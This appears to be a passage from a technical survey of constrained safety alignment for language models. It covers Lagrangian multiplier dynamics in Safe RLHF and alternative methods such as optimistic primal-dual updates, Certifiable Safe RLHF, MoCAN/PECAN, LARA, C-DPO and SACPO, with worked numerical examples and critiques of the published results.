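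A budget of −3 is harder to interpret. If the model fits well, a single response with a cost of −3 has about a 5% chance of an unsafe label. But the budget limits the average, and very different policies can average −3. In one, every response costs −3. In another, 90% of responses cost −4 and 10% cost +6. In a third, 60% cost −9 and 40% cost +6. All three meet the budget exactly, though the share of responses with a positive cost ranges from zero to 40%.

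The scale of the cost scores also changes when developers retrain the cost model, as Dai and colleagues did in every round. From the second round, they added a small penalty on squared scores, which pulls the scores toward zero. The same budget may therefore be stricter in one round than in another. To find the harm rate that corresponds to a budget, developers have to label a sample of the trained policy's responses and count the harmful ones.

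Dai and colleagues used these settings, to which the last row adds a worked example:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost budget | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting multiplier | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier learning rate | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Multiplier after one update at 5 over budget | 1.05 | 0.55 | 1.22 |

The budget is probably lower because the first round had already shifted responses toward lower costs. With a budget of zero, the constraint might have had no effect in the later rounds.

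### A multiplier that starts slowly and then runs away

Safe RLHF adds $\alpha\lambda J_C$ to the logarithm of the multiplier at each update, where $J_C$ is the amount over budget. With the first round's learning rate of 0.01 and a constant violation of 5, the multiplier moves as follows:

| Updates | Starting from 1 | Starting from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.1005 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.101 |
| 10 | 1.94 | 0.105 |
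| 15 | 3.56 | 0.108 |
| 20 | 15.6 | 0.111 |

The multiplier takes about 180 updates to climb from 0.1 to 1, then only 20 more to pass 15. Adding $\alpha J_C$ directly to the multiplier would raise it from 0.1 to 1 in 18 updates.

When a policy stays 5 under budget for about 180 updates, the multiplier falls from 1 to 0.1. If the policy then starts producing harmful responses, cost has only 9% of the weight in the objective, and this share barely changes for dozens of updates. Once the multiplier starts growing quickly, cost soon has nearly all the weight. A ceiling on the multiplier, like the one in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, limits this growth but doesn't make the multiplier respond sooner.

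Dai and colleagues plotted the multiplier and the moving average of the cost for the first round, a run of about 300 steps. They cite the plot as evidence that the multiplier shrinks once the policy meets the constraint. The plot covers only this run, which had a budget of zero, so it doesn't show how the multiplier behaved with the later settings.

### Lag and oscillation

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the multiplier's behavior using control theory. The standard update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so the penalty is strongest just as the cost comes back down to the limit. This pushes the cost well below the limit, the multiplier declines, and the cost eventually rises past the limit again.

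Choosing the multiplier's step size involves a tradeoff. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a multiplier that reacts too slowly lets the policy violate its constraints, while one that reacts too aggressively makes the policy overly conservative. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the instability to multiplier adjustments that lag behind rapid policy changes. Safe RLHF's moving average of the cost adds to this lag.

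A good starting value for the multiplier helps only briefly. Stooke and colleagues point out that the multiplier can drift from the right value even if it starts there, because each update only partly optimizes the policy. They also note that convergence proofs have relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy, which allows many violations before the penalty takes full effect.

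Their remedy adds to the multiplier a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is changing. In a simulated robot task where the standard method oscillated throughout training, adding these terms damped the swings and greatly reduced violations.

### Why the updates can cycle

Li and colleagues illustrate the underlying problem with a simple game. In its smallest version, one player adjusts $x$ to maximize the product $xy$, and the other adjusts $y$ to minimize it. The solution is $x=y=0$. With a step size of 0.1, the updates are

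$$x \leftarrow x + 0.1\,y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - 0.1\,x$$

Starting from $x=1$ and $y=0$, the pair circles the solution without approaching it. Updating both variables at once moves them about 0.5% farther away with each step. After 63 steps they have gone around once, and their distance from the solution has grown from 1 to 1.37. Updating them in turn, as Safe RLHF does with the policy and multiplier, keeps them on a closed loop, so they never converge.

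However, the average of those 63 outward-spiraling points is only 0.06 from the solution, because points on opposite sides cancel. This is why many guarantees apply to the average of the iterates (the successive policies and multipliers) and not to the last one, which developers normally deploy. Developers could use the average policy by saving every version of the model and picking one at random for each response. Averaging the networks' parameters would generally produce a different policy.

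Preference training differs from this game because the KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference model, which damps the swings. Whether the damping is strong enough depends on the step size. Li and colleagues test this with two responses, with rewards 1 and 0. The constraint lets the policy choose the first at most 30% of the time, which is how often the reference model chooses it, so the reference model is the solution. With $\beta=0.05$ and step sizes of 0.6, the ordinary method diverges.

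A linear approximation near the solution suggests that this failure is avoidable. When the policy and multiplier update together, they spiral in toward the solution if both step sizes are below about 0.24. If the multiplier updates after the policy, they still converge with step sizes of 0.6, although slowly. The example shows that ordinary updates can fail in a simple alignment problem, but it doesn't show that they usually fail.

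### The optimistic primal-dual method

Li and colleagues' own method anticipates where the policy and multiplier are heading. "Primal" refers to the policy and "dual" to the multiplier. The method keeps a current version and a predicted version of each, and repeats four steps:

1. Predict the next policy by improving the current one against the previously predicted multiplier.
2. Predict the next multiplier by adjusting the current one for the previously predicted policy's violation.
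3. Update the current policy using the new predicted multiplier.
4. Update the current multiplier using the new predicted policy's violation.

Each policy step includes an extra KL term that keeps the new policy near the current one.

In the experiments, Li and colleagues use a shortcut for the multiplier. If $g_t$ is the latest gradient for the multiplier, they replace it with

$$2g_t - g_{t-1} = g_t + (g_t - g_{t-1})$$

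Suppose the gradient equals the violation, which falls from 3 to 1. The ordinary update still raises the multiplier because the policy is over budget. The optimistic update uses $2\times 1-3=-1$, so it starts lowering the multiplier before the cost reaches the limit. This correction is the same as Stooke and colleagues' proportional term, with equal weight on the violation and its change. In the game with $x$ and $y$, optimistic updates reduce the distance from the solution to about 0.73 after 63 steps, while ordinary simultaneous updates increase it to 1.37.

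The main theorem guarantees last-iterate convergence. If the policy can be any distribution over responses, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi_t) + (\lambda^*-\hat\lambda_t)^2 \le C\rho^{\,t-1}, \qquad 0<\rho<1$$

Here $\hat\pi_t$ and $\hat\lambda_t$ are the current policy and multiplier, $\pi^*$ and $\lambda^*$ are the optimal ones, and $C$ is a constant. The error bound shrinks by a fixed proportion at every step. The proof assumes suitable step sizes and three further conditions:

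- Some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare.
- The reward and constraint scores are bounded.
- The reference model gives every possible response at least some minimum probability, $p_{\min}$.

The minimum-probability condition is demanding for a language model. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{450}$ responses of 100 tokens, so the least likely one has a probability of at most $10^{-450}$.

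For neural networks, Li and colleagues prove only that the final policy is near the optimum. This result also assumes that the network can satisfy the constraints with room to spare, that small parameter changes have a limited effect on log-probabilities, and that every update is nearly exact. The remaining error depends on the quality of the updates and on $p_{\min}$, so the bound could be very loose for a real model.

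The optimistic approach had already worked on ordinary constrained reinforcement learning problems. In the experiments in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), an optimistic method barely oscillated, while oscillation caused a standard method's final policy to violate its constraint.

To test their method on a language model, Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with the first-round Beaver reward and cost models on about 27,000 prompts. They deliberately chose step sizes that would destabilize the ordinary method. The policy's learning rate was about 5 times Dai and colleagues', and the multiplier's was 0.5, which is 50 times the first-round value. With the cost 5 over budget, a single ordinary update at this step size would raise the multiplier from 1 to about 12.

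The optimistic method satisfied the safety constraint and kept a competitive reward, while the ordinary method ended with worse safety. On test prompts, the optimistic method also had higher average scores for both helpfulness and safety. These results show that it tolerates poor step sizes better, but not that it beats a well-tuned baseline. The experiment departs from the theory because only the multiplier update was optimistic, while the policy was trained with standard PPO. All the scores came from reward and cost models, without human judgments.

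### Certifiable Safe RLHF: a fixed penalty

One can also remove the moving multiplier altogether. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace it with a fixed penalty weight $M$ that applies only when the average cost exceeds the budget:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r] - M\max\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-b,\;0\big)$$

Training includes the usual KL penalty. Unlike a fixed weight on cost, this penalty does not push the policy to lower its cost further once the cost is within budget.

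For the three responses discussed earlier, the right multiplier at a budget of zero was 0.61. Any fixed penalty above 0.61 gives exactly the same optimal policy as the constraint, so developers only have to guess high enough. If they guess too low, the policy goes over budget. A penalty of 0.8 is enough for a budget of zero, but it is too low for a budget of −0.96, where it leaves the average cost at −0.52.

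In practice, the penalty is on only when a batch's average cost is over budget. With a weight of 20 and a correct multiplier of 0.61, it would need to be on for about 3% of updates to hold the policy at the limit. The method has no multiplier that can lag or drift, but its updates still alternate between no pressure on cost and very strong pressure.

Pandit and colleagues also found that the penalty's size matters. When they varied its weight between 3 and 10 during training, many responses to jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) still scored as unsafe. With a fixed weight of 30, every response scored as safe, but many became much less helpful. They used a weight of 20 in their main experiments.

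Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model with a safety classifier, fine-tuned from Llama 2 on 2,500 labeled prompt-response pairs, that gives the probability that a response is unsafe. They argue that Safe RLHF's comparisons can push a safe response's cost above zero, because five responses produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels. But in Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF loss, every comparison includes a safety label for each of its two responses, so comparisons cannot outnumber labels. With the labels weighted this way, the safe response in Pandit and colleagues' example gets a cost of −0.45 instead of +0.1.

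Their measurements give a stronger reason for the change. On 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's test data, the original cost model labeled 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe, while a version of the new model trained on Safe RLHF's data mislabeled 22. The original model was 58% accurate overall, far below the 85% to 96% that Dai and colleagues reported, so the two groups may have applied it differently.

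Pandit and colleagues tested each change separately on JailbreakBench, a set of 200 jailbreak prompts. Human evaluators and WildGuard, an external safety classifier, judged the responses:

| Cost model | Training method | Safe (human) | Safe and helpful (human) | Safe (WildGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Learned multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
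| New classifier | Learned multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Both changes help, the cost model slightly more than the penalty. The third row may understate how well a learned multiplier can work. The new costs lie between 0 and 1, so violations are much smaller than on Safe RLHF's scale. With a violation of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.01, the multiplier would need about 190 updates to rise from 1 to 20, whereas the fixed penalty starts at 20. A fair comparison would use a larger learning rate to match the new scale.

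### What "certifiable" covers

The certificate is a theorem about the optimal policy for the penalized objective without the KL term. If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ and $M \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, this policy exceeds the budget by at most $\epsilon$ and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the budget. The proof is by contradiction. If the policy exceeded the budget by more than $\epsilon$, the penalty would be larger than $R_{\max}$ and the total would be negative, so a policy within the budget would do better.

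The last step works only if the policy within the budget has a nonnegative average reward. Suppose a safe response has reward −1 and exactly meets the budget, while an unsafe one has reward +1 and exceeds the budget by 0.15. For $\epsilon=0.1$, the theorem requires a penalty of 10. The unsafe response then scores $1-1.5=-0.5$, which is higher than the safe response's −1, so the optimal policy exceeds the budget by more than the guaranteed limit of 0.1. Doubling the required penalty fixes the proof.

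With the settings used in training, the theorem guarantees little. Pandit and colleagues clipped scores at 50. If rewards can be that large, a penalty of 20 guarantees only that the average cost exceeds the budget by no more than 2.5, even with nonnegative rewards. Costs cannot exceed 1, so any policy would meet that bound. Guaranteeing a violation of at most 0.05 would take a penalty of 1,000. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they use a moderate penalty and do not use $R_{\max}$ to set it.

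The budget is unclear. The paper lists thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5, but an average of numbers between 0 and 1 can't be that low. If these values are literal, the penalty would never switch off, and the method would amount to a fixed weight on cost. If the minus signs are only a convention, the budget is 0.4 or 0.5. A policy could then meet the 0.4 budget even if 40% of its responses were scored as certainly unsafe, because the theorem, like Safe RLHF's constraint, limits only the average.

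Finally, the theorem bounds the cost model's scores, not actual harm. Pandit and colleagues had people check responses to 1,000 prompts. The new cost model marked 898 of the trained policy's responses as safe, but the reviewers judged 56 of those (about 6%) unsafe. If the cost model understates the true average cost by $\delta$, the true violation can be as large as $\epsilon+\delta$, and the theorem does not limit $\delta$. In a separate analysis of choosing the best of several sampled responses, Pandit and colleagues do account for errors in the reward and cost models, and they find that drawing more samples can then weaken the guarantee.

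## Computing the multiplier before training

Safe RLHF alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier during training, and these updates can overshoot or cycle. Huang and colleagues compute the multiplier first and then train the policy once with that fixed weight. They can do this because the closed-form solution gives the best policy for every multiplier, which lets them predict the average cost at any multiplier from the reference model's responses before training the policy.

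### The dual function

For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the best policy is the closed-form solution $\pi_\lambda$. Substituting it into the KL-penalized objective leaves $\beta \log Z_\lambda(x)$ for each prompt, where $Z_\lambda(x)$ is the sum that normalizes its probabilities. Averaging over prompts and restoring the budget term gives the dual function:

$$D(\lambda) = \lambda b + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}} \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

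The trained policy no longer appears in this formula. Evaluating it takes only responses from the reference model and their scores. Its slope is also simple:

$$D'(\lambda) = b - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c]$$

The function falls while $\pi_\lambda$ is over budget and rises while it is under. For the three-response example with $\beta = 1$ and a budget of zero, it takes these values:

| Multiplier | 0 | 0.3 | 0.61 | 1 | 2 |
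|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual function | 2.07 | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.76 | 3.22 |
| Average cost of $\pi_\lambda$ | 1.49 | 0.89 | 0 | −0.96 | −1.71 |

The minimum is at 0.61, the multiplier found earlier by solving an equation.

The dual function is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is a straight line in $\lambda$ with slope $b - \mathbb{E}[c]$. The dual function is the maximum of these lines at each $\lambda$, and a maximum of straight lines is always convex. Its second derivative is the variance of the cost under $\pi_\lambda$, averaged over prompts and divided by $\beta$. In the example, the variance at the minimum is 2.95, so raising the multiplier by 0.1 lowers the average cost by about 0.3.

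### Why there is no duality gap

Minimizing $D$ would be of little use if its minimum exceeded the best value any policy within the budget could reach. The difference between these two values is called the duality gap.

The minimum can't be lower than that best value. For a policy within budget, the term $-\lambda(\mathbb{E}[c] - b)$ is zero or positive, so the Lagrangian is at least as large as the policy's KL-penalized reward, and $D(\lambda)$ is at least as large as the Lagrangian.

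It can't be higher either. If the minimum is at a positive $\lambda$, the slope there is zero, so $\pi_\lambda$ meets the budget exactly and the extra term vanishes. If the minimum is at $\lambda = 0$, the slope there is zero or positive, so the unconstrained policy is already within budget. In both cases, a policy within the budget attains the value of $D$. In the example, the constrained policy has an average reward of 1.587 and a KL penalty of 0.024. The difference is the 1.56 in the table.

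This argument assumes that $D$ has a minimum, which strict feasibility guarantees. If some policy has an average cost below the budget by an amount $\rho$, its line rises with slope $\rho$, so $D$ must eventually rise too. Latham and Moharrami (2026) use this in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* to show that the right multiplier is at most the difference between $D(0)$ and that policy's KL-penalized reward, divided by $\rho$. In the example, the policy that always refuses gives a bound of 1.58, so a search only needs to cover multipliers from 0 to 1.58.

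If the budget were −2, only the policy of always refusing would satisfy it, and that policy would meet it exactly. $D$ would then keep decreasing toward −1.10 as the multiplier grew, without ever reaching it, so no finite multiplier would minimize $D$. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), which uses the same dual function, notes that a sufficiently conservative policy is not hard to obtain in practice.

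### Finding the multiplier from stored responses

Huang and colleagues sampled 128 responses from the reference model for each of 1,000 prompts and stored their reward and safety scores. To test a candidate multiplier, they gave each stored response $y_i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\big((r_i - \lambda c_i)/\beta\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((r_j - \lambda c_j)/\beta\big)}$$

where the sum covers the responses to the same prompt. The weighted average of the costs estimates what $\pi_\lambda$ would cost on that prompt, and averaging over prompts gives the slope of $D$. They then moved the multiplier down the slope, setting it to zero if it would have become negative.

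Each step is arithmetic on stored scores, whereas every multiplier update in Safe RLHF requires new responses from the current policy. Developers can reuse the scores for other budgets and other values of $\beta$, so before they train anything, they can see how much reward they would lose under each budget.

### Improvement over the reference model

Huang and colleagues do not set an absolute limit on cost. They require the trained policy to beat the reference model by a margin $m$ in average safety score $g$, which is the cost with its sign reversed:

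$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g(x,y)] \ge m$$

This form suits scores learned from comparisons. Comparisons leave an unknown offset in each prompt's scores, and an absolute limit depends on those offsets. For example, adding 3 to all the costs in the three-response example makes them 1, 2 and 5, so no policy can meet a budget of zero.

The relative constraint compares both policies on the same prompts, so the offset shifts their average costs equally and cancels. The reference model's average cost in the example was −0.33, so a budget of zero allows the policy's average cost to be 0.33 higher than the reference model's. The shift raises the reference model's average cost to 2.67 and the limit to 3, and the multiplier is still 0.61.

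If the scale has a trustworthy zero, developers can convert an absolute limit to a margin by subtracting the reference model's average from the limit. Without a trustworthy zero, they can set a margin for how much safer the policy must become, but they can't tell from it whether the result is safe enough. A large improvement on a very unsafe reference model may still leave many harmful responses.

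### MoCAN and PECAN

The two algorithms differ in where they get the scores. MoCAN (model-based constrained alignment via dualization) uses existing reward and safety models. After computing the multiplier $\lambda$, it scores pairs of responses with $r + \lambda g$ and picks the winner of each pair at random, using the Bradley–Terry probability for the difference in scores. It then trains the policy on these artificial preferences with DPO. The random draw matters because DPO estimates the size of the difference from how often each response wins. If the higher-scoring response always won, the loss would keep pushing the two responses' probabilities apart.

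PECAN, the preference-based version, needs only human comparisons for helpfulness and safety. It first trains one model on each kind of comparison with DPO. For a DPO-trained model $\pi$, the quantity $\beta\rho_\pi(x,y)$ equals the underlying score up to a constant for each prompt. With $\pi_r$ for the helpfulness model and $\pi_g$ for the safety model, PECAN therefore uses

$$\beta\,\rho_{\pi_r}(x,y) + \lambda\beta\,\rho_{\pi_g}(x,y)$$

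as the combined score. The unknown constants would spoil an absolute limit, but they cancel in the margin. PECAN finds the multiplier from stored log-probabilities and trains a third model on artificial preferences. Developers can reuse models they have already trained with DPO, provided they know the value of $\beta$ used for each.

Huang and colleagues started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B and used about 27,000 training comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. MoCAN used scores from the first-round Beaver models. Training each policy took about 15 hours on one 48 GB GPU. They estimate that Safe RLHF would need 40 to 60 hours, extrapolating from another method's running time.

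### Predicted and measured safety gains

Huang and colleagues trained eight MoCAN models with different multipliers and compared each one's gain in safety score with the gain predicted from the stored samples:

| Multiplier | Predicted gain | Measured gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
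| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six predictions fall inside the interval or on its edge, and the other two models were safer than predicted. The errors are small relative to a range of nearly 7 points. At the three largest multipliers, however, the middle of the interval is below the prediction, so the models tended to fall slightly short where the safety requirement was strictest.

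The same cost model produced both the predictions and the measurements, so their agreement shows that training achieved the intended trade-off between two scores. It does not show whether the scores track harm. One published response illustrates the difference. When asked how to write a convincing phishing email, the model with a multiplier of 2 said that doing so was illegal, then described the features that make such emails convincing.

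GPT-4 Turbo also compared the models' responses with the reference model's. At any given level of helpfulness, MoCAN was the safest of the methods tested, which included single-objective DPO and the first Beaver model. PECAN did slightly worse than MoCAN. Huang and colleagues attribute this to PECAN's scores, which come from the DPO models' log-probabilities and were less well calibrated than the Beaver models' scores at predicting human choices on test pairs. The safety win rates need some caution because the instructions for judging safety began by asking GPT-4 Turbo to evaluate "helpfulness and quality."

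### Where the prediction can fail

The calculation can only reweight sampled responses. A response the reference model gives 1% of the time is missing from 82% of samples of 20 and from 28% of samples of 128. If the missing responses are the safe and helpful ones, the budget looks harder to meet than it is, so the multiplier comes out too high. Huang and colleagues saw this when they used fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially with large margins. The number of prompts mattered less, and about 600 were enough for a stable estimate.

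Missing harmful responses would cause the opposite error, and a small $\beta$ makes it worse. Huang and colleagues trained MoCAN with $\beta = 0.1$, so a one-point advantage in the combined score multiplies a response's probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Suppose a response has a probability of one in 10,000 under the reference model and scores one point above all the others. The ideal policy would give it more often than all the others combined, but a sample of 128 responses would almost certainly miss it.

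Given this, the close match in the table is a little surprising. Two errors may be offsetting each other. The sample understates how far the ideal policy would move from the reference model, and a network trained for a few passes over the data doesn't move as far as the ideal policy would.

The theory lets the policy be any distribution over responses, but a network can represent only some distributions, and training may not find the best of them. The multiplier that is right for the ideal policy can therefore leave the trained policy violating the constraint. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of one-shot methods in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, although three of them had worked on the original method. They returned to an iterative procedure that alternates between training the policy for the current multiplier and updating the multiplier.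 They prove that this procedure can find the best constrained policy up to an error that depends on how well the network can represent the ideal one. However, it gives up the main advantage of the one-shot approach, which is training the policy only once. Checking whether the trained model meets the constraint, and retraining only if it doesn't, would take less compute.

Errors in the score models also carry over. If $\varepsilon$ is the typical error in the difference between two responses' safety scores, measured on the reference model's responses, Huang and colleagues prove that the true safety gain falls short of the margin by at most

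$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2}}\left(1 + \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right]}\,\right)$$

The bound is about $1.4\varepsilon$ for a policy that stays close to the reference model. It rises to $7.8\varepsilon$ for a policy that always gives a response the reference model gives 1% of the time, and to $71\varepsilon$ if the reference model gives that response once in 10,000 times. A score model that is accurate on ordinary responses can still be wrong about the rare ones that training makes common.

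### Maximizing safety above a floor on helpfulness

Latham and Moharrami study the same calculation when the only data are a fixed set of comparisons from several "preference oracles." An oracle is a source of judgments, such as a group of people or a single criterion like safety. In their main case, the policy maximizes the average reward of a target population while keeping a protected group's average reward above a floor.

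The analysis also covers errors in the learned rewards. If $\varepsilon_2$ bounds the error in the constrained reward, the final policy misses the floor by at most $\varepsilon_2$ plus a term inversely proportional to the number of multiplier updates. A conservative variant raises the floor by $\varepsilon_2$ and then finds the multiplier by bisection. It returns no policy if it cannot certify that the raised floor is attainable. The proofs assume that each reward is a weighted sum of known features and that averages over the policy can be computed exactly.

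Latham and Moharrami's experiment on PKU-SafeRLHF maximizes the safety score and constrains helpfulness, the reverse of Safe RLHF. They turned each prompt and response into a vector of 768 numbers with a text-embedding model and fitted the two rewards to about 74,000 training comparisons. They set the helpfulness floor at 70% of the way from the reference policy's average helpfulness to the highest average available.

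| | Reference policy, training data | New policy, training data | New policy, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | −1.900 | −1.603 | −1.604 |
| Helpfulness score | −0.887 | −0.648 | −0.629 |
| Shortfall from the floor of −0.647 | 0.239 | 0.001 | 0 |

Both scores rose and the policy essentially met the floor, but no language model was trained. For each prompt, the "policy" only divides probability between the two responses in the dataset, so its averages are easy to compute exactly.

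The test result is also hard to interpret. The floor is an absolute number computed on the training prompts, so it is subject to the offsets that a margin would cancel. Latham and Moharrami discuss this problem but give no reference-policy score for the test prompts, so part of the better helpfulness score on those prompts could come from the prompts themselves.

The theoretical guarantee is too weak to help in this case. In its simplest form, the error bound grows with $e^{2B}$, where $B$ limits the size of the reward's weights. The fitted weights had a size of about 116, so this factor is roughly $10^{100}$. The bound is then no tighter than its trivial maximum of 232 points, while the largest possible gain in helpfulness was 0.34.

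### Using the multiplier at decoding time

Once the multiplier is known, training the policy is optional. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes LARA, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses the combined score to choose among its responses. In the main version, called Best-of-20, the model generates 20 responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$.

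To find the multiplier, the researchers sampled 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails and ran a binary search for the point where the estimated cost met the budget. They repeated the search on 10,000 random resamplings of the data, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the results as a cautious choice. For a version of Llama-3.2-3B fine-tuned on Alpaca's instructions, different budgets gave these results:

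| Cost budget | Multiplier | Average cost with Best-of-20 |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | not attainable |

The policy met every attainable budget. The last rows show that the method reaches its limit abruptly. Best-of-20 can never be safer than the safest of its 20 responses, and at a multiplier of 17 it already selects almost entirely for safety. A trained policy could be safer by making rare safe responses common.

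Best-of-20 matches the constrained optimum only approximately, although the paper presents the two as matching. The optimum spreads probability according to $e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$, while Best-of-20 always picks the sample with the highest combined score, $r-\lambda c$. In the three-response example, with the correct multiplier of 0.61, the harmful answer has the highest combined score, 1.78. Best-of-20 would return it whenever it appeared among the 20 samples, which happens 99.97% of the time, so the average cost would be about 2 instead of zero. The match is closer across many prompts and with a small $\beta$, because the reweighting then also puts nearly all the weight on the top-scoring sample. The researchers also recommend sampling at least as many responses at deployment as when calculating the multiplier, since the multiplier would be wrong for a smaller sample.

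The budgets, chosen to suit each model's starting cost, were −4 for Llama and +0.8 for a second model, Qwen-2.5-3B. The paper describes cost models trained with the standard Bradley–Terry loss. If that means they were trained on comparisons alone, without safety labels, zero has no special meaning on either scale, and a margin over the reference model would have been a more natural constraint.

On 1,024 test prompts scored by the unified Beaver models, LARA with Best-of-20 had the best trade-off among the methods that leave the weights unchanged. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a training method based on DPO, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF was still better overall. When GPT-4o mini judged the responses, changing the multiplier made almost no difference. The researchers explain this by arguing that GPT-4o mini's helpfulness and harmlessness scores largely measured the same thing, since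 their correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. That is plausible, but the same result would occur if the multiplier mostly changed features that only the learned score models detect.

LARA can also steer a model token by token, though the researchers call this version a heuristic. Computing the exact next-token probabilities would require a sum over every possible continuation of the response. All three token-level methods they tried made responses less harmful but also less helpful than the original model's, as scored by the Beaver models. Best-of-20 avoids the sum by scoring finished responses, but it has to generate 20 responses for every one it returns.

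## Safety constraints in direct preference optimization

MoCAN and PECAN compute the multiplier separately, then use DPO only to train the policy. Three other methods build the safety constraint into DPO. C-DPO relabels the preference pairs whenever the multiplier changes, SACPO runs DPO once for each objective, and SafeDPO uses safety labels to edit the pairs once.

Two responses from the earlier example can be used to compare them: the careful answer (reward 1, cost −1) and the harmful answer (reward 3, cost +2). The reference model makes both answers equally likely, and $\beta = 1$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 88% of helpfulness judgments favor the harmful answer. Ordinary DPO on those judgments makes the harmful answer 7.4 times as likely as the careful one.

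### C-DPO: relabeling pairs as the multiplier changes

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, solve the same problem as Safe RLHF, with a budget on average cost. For the current multiplier $\lambda$, they score both responses in every pair with $r - \lambda c$ and call the higher-scoring one $y_+$ and the other $y_-$. They then minimize the usual DPO loss on the relabeled pairs:

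$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho_\pi(x,y_+)-\rho_\pi(x,y_-)\big]\Big)$$

Next, they sample four responses to each of 1,000 prompts from the trained policy and use the average cost to update the multiplier. After 15 rounds, they keep the model with the highest reward among those within budget.

In the sample pair, the harmful answer scores $3-2\lambda$ and the careful answer scores $1+\lambda$. The careful answer is therefore labeled as preferred only when $\lambda$ exceeds $2/3$.

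The equivalence proof assumes that some policy strictly satisfies the constraint and that the dataset is large, with each response winning at its Bradley–Terry probability. At the correct multiplier of 0.61, the harmful answer should win 54% of the time. In the implementation it wins every time, because Liu and colleagues pick the response with the higher score to save computation. DPO therefore favors the harmful answer by more than the correct ratio of 1.2 to 1. MoCAN avoids this by drawing the winners at random. When the multiplier is just above two thirds, DPO favors the careful answer too strongly. With enough training on this one pair, the average cost would jump from +2 to −1 without settling at the budget of zero. Across thousands of prompts, the switches happen at different multipliers, so the average cost changes more smoothly.

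Liu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 15,000 pairs from BeaverTails, using the first-round Beaver models for the scores and a budget of zero. The multiplier started at 0.5 and settled near 0.4. They compared the results with Beaver-v1, the first Safe RLHF model, on 2,000 test prompts:

| | Before DPO | DPO | Beaver-v1 | C-DPO, λ = 1 | C-DPO, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1.78 | 6.16 | 0.39 | 2.90 | 4.26 |
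| Average cost | 10.63 | 12.45 | −11.64 | −9.47 | −0.58 |
| Standard deviation of cost | 19.72 | 18.63 | 10.14 | 12.41 | 16.70 |

The paper reports much higher reward than Safe RLHF "under the same safety constraint." Both models meet the cost budget, but the cost of Beaver-v1, the Safe RLHF model, is far below it. The model with $\lambda = 1$ is a closer comparison, with 2.5 points more reward and about 2 points more cost than Beaver-v1. Some of that reward gain may come from the starting model, since Beaver-v1 began as Alpaca-7B.

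The spread of costs also matters. If the costs followed a normal distribution, about 49% of responses from the $\lambda = 0.4$ model would have a positive cost, compared with 13% for Beaver-v1. But neither model is reliably safe, since both gave instructions when asked how to smuggle goods across a border.

### SACPO: one objective, then the other

The optimal policy for a given multiplier multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$. This factor equals $e^{r/\beta} \cdot e^{-\lambda c/\beta}$, so one can apply the two parts in separate training runs. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, by Wachi, Tran and colleagues, introduces SACPO, a method that does this.

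The first run is ordinary DPO on helpfulness comparisons, and it produces a policy $\pi_r$. The second run uses safety comparisons, with $\pi_r$ as its reference model and $\beta/\lambda$ as its coefficient:

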